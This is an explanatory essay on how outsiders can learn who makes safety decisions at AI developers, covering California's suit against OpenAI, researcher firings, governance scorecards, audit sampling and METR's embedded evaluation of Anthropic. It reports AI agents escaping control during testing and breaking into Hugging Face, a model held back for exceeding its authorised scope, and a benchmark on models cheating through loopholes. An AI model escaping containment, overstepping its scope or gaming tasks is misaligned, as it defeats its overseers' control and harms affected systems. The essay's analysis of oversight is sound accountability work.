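State attorneys general have power over OpenAI that they lack over Anthropic or Meta, because OpenAI began as a charity. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, written by opponents of the restructuring, cites California cases for the rule that a charity's assets are held in trust and the Attorney General must make sure they serve the charity's purpose. In a December 2024 letter quoted in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, a deputy in his office relied on the same idea, citing articles of incorporation under which OpenAI's assets are "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purpose.

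This power has already changed a decision. OpenAI dropped its first restructuring plan in May 2025 after discussions with the offices of Attorneys General Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, according to Idaho Business Review's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). Fortune reported that more than 30 people, nine of them former OpenAI employees, had asked the two offices to intervene. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders can compare what management proposed with what it later did and see who influenced the change.

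The agreements that followed entitle the Attorneys General to meetings, notice of certain changes, and outside experts. The offices could use these rights to answer questions that no document settles, such as when the committee's members learned of a particular risk. But OpenAI's representatives are not under oath in a meeting, and the offices don't have to tell anyone what they heard. The notice rights concern changes in formal authority, so they would not apply if management stopped sending the committee its best information.

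### California's suit against OpenAI

After relying on cooperation, Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September and served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November it sued the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco.

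California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims against OpenAI. The first is that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models, violating the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, because it endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves.

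In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards when it experimented with models, "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its protections could not contain the models. If the state can prove the breach of internal policy, it will have documented a case of decoupling.

These are still allegations, which the state pleads "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them to be true but does not claim direct knowledge. The complaint's introduction attributes the choices to OpenAI as a whole and does not identify the manager who let a test continue or the policy that should have stopped it. The phrase "ignored or missed" also combines two different failures, since only ignoring a warning involves a decision. The introduction also treats the Foundation and the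 company together as "OpenAI", although the Foundation is supposed to oversee the company. To learn whether oversight failed, the court would have to ask what each knew.

One fact is firmer because it comes from OpenAI, which told the Attorney General's office, which had a subpoena, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is about three times the 27 such incidents it had publicly disclosed, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). As IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out, the 80 are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, so many may have been minor. The gap still matters because OpenAI had published a policy on 16 September of leaning towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain", as Reuters reported in Mint's *Trouble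 mounts for OpenAI*.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's response to the state's subpoenas consisted of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times, for *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri disagreed, saying in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to. He also said the suit seemed to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major lab had identified. The quoted parts of his statement do not address the alleged breach of internal policies.

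The case had not moved beyond allegations by early December 2026. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's answer was not due until about mid-December. OpenAI may first ask the judge to dismiss the case. If the case survives, the state can question executives under oath and demand internal messages, including those from 27 June, when OpenAI's responders decided that the suspicious evaluation could continue. A settlement would probably come sooner and reveal less unless California insisted on publishing the facts.

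Other suits could reach other developers. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want a court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, a demand that is ambitious and easy to attack. But if a judge lets even part of the suit proceed, executives might have to testify about internal decisions at companies for which almost no such testimony exists.

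### Federal investigators and SB 53

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and it generally keeps what it collects confidential until it sues, settles or publishes a report. Its interest in deceptive statements could extend to claims about governance. For example, a company might be deceiving customers if it told them an independent committee must approve each release when management could go ahead without it. Nothing public shows that the FTC is pursuing that question.

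California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some governance promises enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to a state office, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which may reach $1 million per violation. In February a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Neither the group nor OpenAI can settle whether it complied. The heading of California's November complaint lists the competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53, though the competition law allows the state to rely on breaches of other statutes.

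SB 53 also protects certain employees, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous channel for concerns and report those concerns to their officers and directors at least quarterly. This lets staff reach the board without going through their managers, which matters at OpenAI, where one head of safety now receives the findings on several major risks. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators.

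### Staff who speak and staff who don't

The employees who know most about how decisions are made also have the most to lose by describing them. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on long-term risks, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Days later the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had required departing staff to agree never to criticise the company or mention the agreement, at the risk of losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then released most former employees from the terms. Public Citizen, a consumer group and now one of the four nonprofits suing the developers, noted that current and former staff published an open letter on 4 June asking AI companies to protect whistleblowers and drop such restrictions.

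Terms like these distort what outsiders hear even if the company never enforces them. Suppose ten employees would know if a model had skipped a required review, and each would have a 20% chance of saying so publicly. The chance that at least one would speak is 89%, so silence would be good evidence that the model had not skipped the review. An observer who initially put the probability of a skipped review at 50% should lower it to about 10%. If a threat to their shares reduces each employee's chance of speaking to 2%, the chance that anyone would speak falls to 18%, and the same silence should lower the observer's estimate only to 45%. These figures are illustrative and assume that the employees decide independently and nobody invents a story. Because the 2024 terms were secret, outsiders had no reason to discount the silence.

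The people who do speak are also unusual in that they tend to have left already, to disagree strongly, or to be able to afford the loss, and some go on to work for competitors. Confidentiality terms push them towards general complaints about culture, because a company can most easily claim dates and committee names as secrets. An outsider trying to find out who approved a release therefore gets many opinions about the company's priorities but few facts about particular decisions.

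OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how hard it is to weigh such accounts. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported on 2 October that an internal investigation had found that they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their own version six days later.

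Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the evaluation organisation that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and that he denied leaking anything.

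OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They wrote that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They declined to give details because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

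Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right, and they may overlap. If OpenAI has a strict rule about what staff may tell evaluators, it could have enforced the rule sincerely against people who thought they were doing their jobs. To test the company's account, an investigator would need the policy in force when the messages were sent, the messages themselves, and evidence of how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar material. A lawsuit by one of the researchers under SB 53 could bring these out. Korbak's case would depend on whether his warnings inside the company contributed to his dismissal, since the law would not protect what he told METR.

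Whatever OpenAI's motive, a researcher who saw three people lose their jobs without knowing exactly what they did wrong will probably say less to outsiders and perhaps less to the safety committee. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that the three said in a letter that they feared this had already begun. They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside assessors. OpenAI answered that debate about safety happens there every day and is often highly critical. Both could be true, because arguing with a manager carries different risks from writing to an evaluator.

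The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's directors, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The public reply came from research leaders, who are part of management. The committee may have looked into the dismissals privately. It has good reason to, because it depends on researchers like these to learn what management leaves out. Asking for the investigation file would be a good sign that it wants its own view of what happens inside the company.

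### A review that the company commissions

OpenAI also paid the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal, and announced the result in March 2024. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents, probably more than any journalist has seen on the subject. They found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

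OpenAI published a summary but not the evidence, so outsiders could not see which witnesses disagreed, what the documents contained or how the lawyers weighed the evidence. The board that commissioned the work chose the questions and decided what to release, and it had an interest in keeping the company stable under the chief executive it had just reinstated. This does not make the findings wrong. A law firm with a reputation to protect is unlikely to invent a conclusion, and Toner later testified, as the summary had said, that no dispute over a particular product caused the dismissal.

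The summary of WilmerHale's review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, which could describe a clash of personalities. At the trial, Toner and Tasha McCauley described how little the board knew. Their complaint was about whether directors could do their job, and it bears on every safety committee OpenAI has set up since. WilmerHale may well have heard the same complaint in its interviews, but the summary left it out, so readers had no way to know.

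## What outside scorecards measure and miss

Most people who want to judge a developer's governance can't subpoena anyone or read a law firm's interview notes. To help them, advocacy groups and research institutes publish scorecards, which rate companies on a list of criteria using what the company and the press have made public. These ratings can show who decides only if a company whose safety committee has real authority scores differently from one whose committee has none.

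### Twenty commitments at OpenAI

In early September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, which publish as Not For Private Gain, rated OpenAI against 20 commitments in its restructuring agreements. The groups had opposed the restructuring, but in November 2025 they called the final terms a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first plan.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
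|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters stay in California; the Charter is public; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee's approval right; its chair's right to observe board meetings; regular meetings with the Attorneys General |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Only the mission counts in safety decisions; staff and resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent directors |
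| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policy and three committees of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board; an annual public report |

The first two rows add up to 13 of the 20 commitments, but the group had evidence of compliance for only five. Some of the eight "presumed" commitments had not come up. For example, the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, and no such change is known. Others cannot be checked from outside. The group wrote that there was no public confirmation that directors had taken their yearly training, "and none would be expected". In cases like this the public record would look the same whether or not OpenAI had kept its promise, so the rating only restates the group's starting assumption.

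The eight include the committee's approval right, the commitment that most directly concerns who decides about releases. OpenAI has not confirmed that this right is still in force.

Four of the five "compliant" ratings concern things that are easy to see from outside, such as where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI meets the commitment on its Charter by keeping the text on its website. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. OpenAI has given little sign of how it regards that promise now, but its view doesn't affect the rating.

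The fifth rating, on the committee's power to halt releases, is the only one that draws on evidence of the committee at work. The group relied on Zico Kolter's testimony that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. This falls a little short of the commitment, which is a power to require safeguards. Management agreed to both requests, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused.

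The group also treated missing information in different ways, so a company that publishes nothing could receive any of three ratings. OpenAI has published neither the contract on the approval right nor the agreement on resources for the nonprofit, but the group presumed compliance with the first and suspected a breach of the second. When it found no public confirmation that three board committees exist, it called compliance uncertain. It had some reason to be more suspicious about resources, because the Foundation had no chief executive and had hired its first full-time staff only in March 2026.

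Some ratings are based on the text of a commitment and others on results. The group gave OpenAI a pass on the Foundation's power over directors because the Foundation still holds the special shares, and it discussed separately whether the Foundation uses that power. The clause requiring directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions is also in place, but the group rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant with it because of the Hugging Face incident and others. That incident is weak evidence of a breach, because directors could have considered only the mission and still presided over a serious technical failure.

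### One appointment, read three ways

The group rated the condition requiring a second nonprofit-only director "to be determined", and Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board within days. About a year after the agreements, *OpenAI Report Card* accepted that his appointment met the condition but called it the "bare minimum", because only two of the Foundation's 11 directors now do not also sit on the commercial board. The same appointment can satisfy a legal checklist, which covers whether the seat is filled, and still count against OpenAI in the Report Card, which assesses whether the board can act independently of the company.

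A third, stricter reading of the California agreement is that an existing director had to leave the commercial board. OpenAI supported this reading when it wrote in *Our structure* that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. If one had, eight of the Foundation's ten directors would have sat on both boards, or 80%. OpenAI added Christiano instead and ended up with nine of 11, or 82%. The difference hardly matters for votes at the Foundation, but adding Christiano meant that nobody had to give up a seat on the commercial board. To find out whether his appointment changed any decision, a grader would need to know what he has seen before a release and whether he has changed his colleagues' minds.

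The Report Card needs careful reading. It places the end of OpenAI's preparedness team "right before" the Hugging Face incident, but the *Financial Times* had dated it to the end of July, after the attack, and OpenAI denies disbanding the team. It also says the restructuring memorandum requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee, when it actually requires the company to supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs. And it calls Christiano's appointment "last minute", though by the Report Card's own count he joined about six weeks early.

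Its introduction says it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. Someone with that view would probably have given a poor grade whatever OpenAI did that year, so the grade carries little information. Not For Private Gain also criticizes OpenAI, but it gave the company credit where it saw grounds to, which makes its complaints more persuasive.

The Report Card is more useful on directors' outside interests, where it draws on documents from the Musk trial. It reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company, while Sam Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras. D'Angelo was an original member of the Safety and Security Committee. A count of board seats leaves out interests like this, though owning shares in a supplier doesn't show that he would rush a release.

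The two scorecards also disagree about OpenAI's mission. Not For Private Gain found no public change to it since the restructuring and rated OpenAI compliant, while the Report Card marked the company down for removing the word "safely". Fortune (2026) traced that removal to OpenAI's tax form for 2024, which the company released in November 2025. The graders therefore chose different starting dates. The wording could matter one day, because directors must judge safety questions by the mission alone, but neither rating identifies a decision that the new wording changed.

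### The governance grade in the AI Safety Index

Unlike the two OpenAI scorecards, which cover one company, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine, using 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. Its staff compiled the evidence, and seven outside experts on AI and its governance gave each company a letter grade in each area they covered. The institute then averaged the grades.

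| Developer | Governance and accountability | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| Z.ai | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | Not rated |

Only one of the four governance indicators concerns the company's structure. The other three cover how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, how good that policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's C reflects the Foundation and its committee. If an expert weighted the indicators equally, structure would account for a quarter of that expert's grade.

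For the structure indicator, the institute looks for legally binding arrangements that could protect safety from financial pressure. It reused its account of OpenAI from the previous edition and its account of Anthropic from the edition before that. The OpenAI entry mentions the Safety and Security Committee but not Kolter's testimony about the committee's two requests for delay, which he gave three weeks before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The Anthropic entry describes how the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors, but not what the trustees did when the company withdrew its promise to pause. Anthropic therefore earned credit for a design that outsiders have not seen in operation.

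Small score changes between editions mean little. OpenAI's average of 2.28 was 0.02 below a C+, and the institute still calls it a C+ in one place. A new expert had joined the panel, and the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Either change could have moved the average that far without any change in OpenAI's governance.

The experts addressed decision rights more fully when they graded the companies' safety frameworks. They criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group, and Meta for giving its board no power over deployment. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release over executives' objections. The experts were right to examine formal authority, but they relied mostly on policies that the companies wrote.

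The whistleblowing indicators come closer to testing what companies do, because one of them covers the company's record rather than its policy. The experts judged that the record did not match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. The gap was widest at Meta, whose policy scored reasonably well even though Meta was enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company.

The institute also surveys the companies, and five of the nine answered its 35 questions this time. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the first edition. Some of the answers contain facts that are hard to find elsewhere. Meta described a planned channel for staff concerns about catastrophic risk, and listed its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk among the final recipients, but no board committee. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only "after some period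 of broad internal use". Knowing the order of testing and use reveals more about OpenAI's practice than a description of its testing policy would.

Replying to the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company improves its score by answering. The institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful and that it struggles to distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. A developer could reasonably object that strong oversight would earn it very little if kept private. The experts disagreed about how to interpret missing information. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some saw "not much to evaluate", while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation.

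AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported the results on 8 July, days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The institute named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment for the breadth of its testing, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind got the same C+. The evidence predated any public news of agents escaping, but the experts did warn that developers were neglecting the risks of using models internally. But none of the six risk-assessment indicators measured whether anyone at a company would stop a test that was going wrong.

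### Ratings that share evidence

Agreement among several scorecards would be stronger evidence if they were independent. Sneha Revanur, one of the institute's seven experts, founded Encode, which co-wrote the September assessment of OpenAI. The institute says it chose panelists who had no conflicts of interest, and Revanur may not have graded governance. The Report Card cites Not For Private Gain for its doubts about the safety committee's resources.

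SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. It groups its indicators under risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance. The governance indicators cover who owns each risk, whether oversight is independent, the company's safety culture and what it discloses. The Future of Life Institute adopted SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but had its own experts do the scoring. If the two organizations agree about a company, their shared evidence may be one reason. Both also grade what a framework contains, so a company can raise its score by rewriting the document.

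Testing the models directly avoids that problem. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a 17-benchmark tracker from Gray Swan, an AI safety company. One benchmark measures how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Such figures could help to show whether a decision had an effect, though they are not direct evidence of who approved a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it did not stay within its authorised scope well enough. Its successor's low cheating rate is what we would expect if OpenAI used the delay to improve the model's behaviour, but ordinary progress in training could have produced it too. Cheating on a task is also a different fault from exceeding authorised scope.

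Kolter chairs the OpenAI committee and is also a co-founder and the chief scientist of Gray Swan. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but readers should still know about the connection when an OpenAI model ranks first. The connection also gives Kolter information about models from a source that OpenAI's management doesn't control, at least once the models are released.

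### The report that OpenAI owes the public

The agreements require OpenAI to report annually on its mission, and those reports could fill many of these gaps. OpenAI completed its restructuring in late October 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. It had not published one by early September, and it is unclear whether it has since.

Publishing the report would settle one of the two commitments that Not For Private Gain left "to be determined", but might add little about the committee, because the report doesn't have to mention the committee's decisions. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, points out that a public benefit corporation's board chooses which benefits and harms to report. OpenAI could devote the report to the Foundation's grants, which are easier to present well than a disputed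 release.

Not For Private Gain asked for more, including how management had told the committee about safety incidents, how the committee responded, and whether it had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It also asked for figures on the committee's funding, staff and access to models, so that readers could compare years, and for cases in which directors' duties to the two boards had conflicted and what the directors decided. Answers about the incidents would reveal more about real authority than all eight "presumed" ratings do.

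### Indicators that would test use and effect

If OpenAI's committee had approved every model without asking a question, the September assessment would probably have differed in only one of its 20 ratings, the one on halting releases, perhaps changing from "compliant" to "presumed compliant". The Index's entry on OpenAI's structure would have been identical. Both scorecards can show that a company has no committee or hides its rules, but they are a poor way to tell an active committee from a passive one.

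Whistleblowing offers a model for doing better. At the top of the Future of Life Institute's transparency scale, a company publishes how many reports it received, what they concerned, what it did about them and how many were anonymous. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, so a company can show how often people use a safeguard without exposing individual cases. A safety committee could publish similar figures:

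| Indicator | What it would show | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of releases and major internal deployments that the committee reviewed beforehand | Whether decisions reach it | Labelling a new model a minor update |
| Days between members receiving the full test results and the launch | Whether they had time to object | Sending an incomplete file early |
| Requests for information that held up a decision | Whether members look beyond what management volunteers | Asking trivial questions |
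| Delays and added safeguards, set against management's earlier dated plan | Whether the committee changed the outcome | Leaving a planned safeguard out of the proposal |
| Analysts whose pay and promotion the committee controls | Whether it has its own source of information | Counting staff on loan from the company |

If OpenAI published the first figure with the number of reviews behind it, readers could also judge Kolter's two formal requests against that number. OpenAI must already have most of these numbers and dates, and it could publish them some months late to protect its commercial plans.

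Graders should not reward a committee for a high number of delays, because it could then raise its score by holding up releases that nobody cared about. A low number proves little either, since managers may be anticipating the committee's objections. These figures would also come from the company, so a scorecard that used them would rely on the company's own account unless someone with access had checked them against the minutes.

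## What auditors and evaluators inside the company can check

Auditors compare an organisation's claims with its records, and they routinely check a company's figures against its minutes. They mostly examine financial accounts, but they also test controls, which are procedures for preventing or catching a particular failure. Examples include a rule that the chief executive must approve each model in writing before its release, and a rule that the safety committee must receive the test results before a launch.

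Auditors check a control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would work if people followed it, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether people did follow it over a period. Companies that store other firms' data often buy a Type I report on the design of their security controls on one date and a Type II report on how those controls worked over several months. The charters and safety policies that AI developers publish help auditors assess only design effectiveness.

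### Following a release through the records

Auditors usually start with a walkthrough, following one decision from proposal to result with the people who handled it. If a developer's procedure requires staff to brief the committee on every new model but sets no deadline, a briefing the day after launch would comply. So the design has failed, even if staff follow the procedure perfectly. The auditor can report that without looking at other releases.

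If the design is sound, the auditor needs a complete list of the decisions the committee should have reviewed. Engineering logs are a better source for this list than the committee's agenda, because they record when each version of a model began answering requests from customers or staff. The agenda leaves out any model that skipped the review, like the one Rosie Campbell described in the Musk lawsuit. For each log entry, the auditor finds the approval, the briefing and the test results, and compares the dates. She also checks the logs for the changes engineers should have made when the committee ordered something, such as a halt or an extra safeguard.

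To find out who decided, she would want more than minutes and dated briefing papers:

- drafts of the minutes, because someone writes the final version after the outcome is known;
- a decision log naming the person who approved each step and any conditions;
- a list of overrides, meaning every case in which someone went ahead despite an objection or without a required step;
- system permissions, which determine who can technically put a model into use or take it down.

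Auditors can learn a good deal from software permissions, which governance documents rarely mention. If a few executives and engineers can launch a model, and the software doesn't enforce the committee's order to halt, the order works only as long as those people obey it.

Auditors can use private interviews to learn what nobody wrote down. They can ask several employees separately who could have stopped a particular release, and how they know. If all of them name the same product executive and nobody mentions the committee, that is strong evidence that the executive holds the real authority, even if the paperwork is in order. The interviews have to be private because employees have good reason to repeat the official procedure if their manager is listening or will read the notes.

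### How much a clean sample proves

Auditors usually check only a sample of decisions. If staff bypass a required review in a share p of all decisions, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions contain no bypass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 59, that chance is just under 5%. An auditor who examines 59 random decisions and finds no bypass can therefore say with 95% confidence that staff bypass the review less than 5% of the time. If she finds one bypass, she needs a sample of 93 decisions to support the same conclusion.

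An auditor needs 59 clean results in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that a procedure fails less than 5% of the time, and no developer makes 59 major releases a year. Suppose a developer makes twelve, and the auditor examines them all and finds that each followed the procedure. She knows the procedure held this year, but she can't rule out a failure rate of up to 22% next year, because a process that failed that often would still produce twelve clean results about one time in twenty. With so few releases, there is no good reason to sample. If one of the twelve skipped its review and she checked only four at random, she would miss it two times in three.

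The calculation also assumes that every decision is equally likely to go wrong. A review is probably most likely to fail when a rival is about to launch or the test results are bad. If one decision in 20 is contested, a random sample of 59 will contain about three, and the auditor will spend most of her time confirming that staff followed the rules for minor updates. She would learn more about who decides by selecting contested decisions, but she could no longer use the result to estimate a failure rate for all decisions.

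Sampling works much better for frequent, low-level decisions than for those of the board and the chief executive, which matter more but are too few for this method. Decisions under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing an activity after a serious alarm are one example. The time of each alarm and each pause should be on record, so an auditor could sample 59 alarms and establish fairly firmly whether the pauses happened.

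An ordinary control test would also fail to show who actually decides. The auditor might confirm that a committee received its papers on time, had a quorum and voted on every model, and give the control a clean opinion, even though the chief executive had in effect made every choice. The audit's terms have to include the question of who decides, so whoever writes them determines how closely the auditor examines it. The terms could, for example, ask the auditor to compare management's first proposal with the approved version and explain each difference.

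### METR's access at Anthropic

Most outsiders who have worked inside AI developers are evaluators. They mainly test models or review a company's case that a model is safe, while auditors check whether the company follows its rules. The two jobs overlap, and an evaluator embedded in a developer, with access to its systems and staff, is well placed to do some of both.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators for the whole industry on 12 September 2026 and committed his own company to them. Anthropic published the details on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six employees of METR, a nonprofit, have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News reports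 in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* that Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend).

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
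| Middle | More internal information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator may challenge publicly |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

Only METR is in the highest category. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and has talked to Hugging Face.

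Under these terms, METR's conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices are not subject to Anthropic's veto. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly without revealing what they cover. "Practices" could include how the company makes decisions, so METR may be free to report on who approves a release. It is less certain that METR can find this out, because its access is modelled on that of risk assessment teams, which don't necessarily see board papers or the Long-Term Benefit Trust's correspondence.

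Legal privilege, which protects confidential communication with lawyers, could be a bigger obstacle. NDTV reports that METR cannot access privileged information, customer data or model architecture, while UA.News says Anthropic can have the same three removed from METR's publications. The difference matters for governance because companies tend to involve lawyers in decisions that might break a policy or a law. If METR can read counsel's advice on a disputed release but not publish it, it can at least tell the public that an important document is missing. If it can't read the advice, it may never learn of the dispute.

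### What METR has reported so far

METR's longest published study of Anthropic began well before the company's September commitment and is separate from it, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen staff interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a wide margin of error.

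METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR.

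That reason is plausible for training methods but much weaker for governance records. The date a committee received a report, or the name of the body that approved a release, would hardly help a competitor train a better model. If Anthropic redacts such facts from a METR report, readers should ask for a different explanation. Readers of METR's report at least know how much they are missing, unlike readers of OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review.

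METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, is closer to an audit finding. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and read Anthropic's policy as meaning that the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

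This is the clearest case so far of an outsider with inside access checking a developer against its own rule. The right to declare a threshold crossed is an important decision right because it determines when the stricter rules begin to apply. METR's view doesn't bind Anthropic, so that right stays inside the company. METR's finding doesn't show who at Anthropic made the original judgment, or whether the board or the trustees heard METR's view before November.

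McCandlish promised an analysis of where Anthropic stands against its safety policy. If Anthropic moves towards METR's reading, dated drafts would help show whether METR caused the change. If it keeps its own reading, it would be nearly as useful to know its reasons and which body accepted them.

In May 2026 METR (2026) also published criticism that was harder for Anthropic to welcome, finding that the section on automated research in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, to a staff survey with a small sample and loosely worded questions. A company that allows such a review to be published, and then gives the reviewer more access, is behaving as if it wants criticism. But METR was reviewing an argument about models. In its 2025 review of another Anthropic risk report, METR listed the kinds of public evidence the company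 had relied on, such as capability tests, an alignment audit and the behaviour of deployed models, and none of them concerns who weighed the results.

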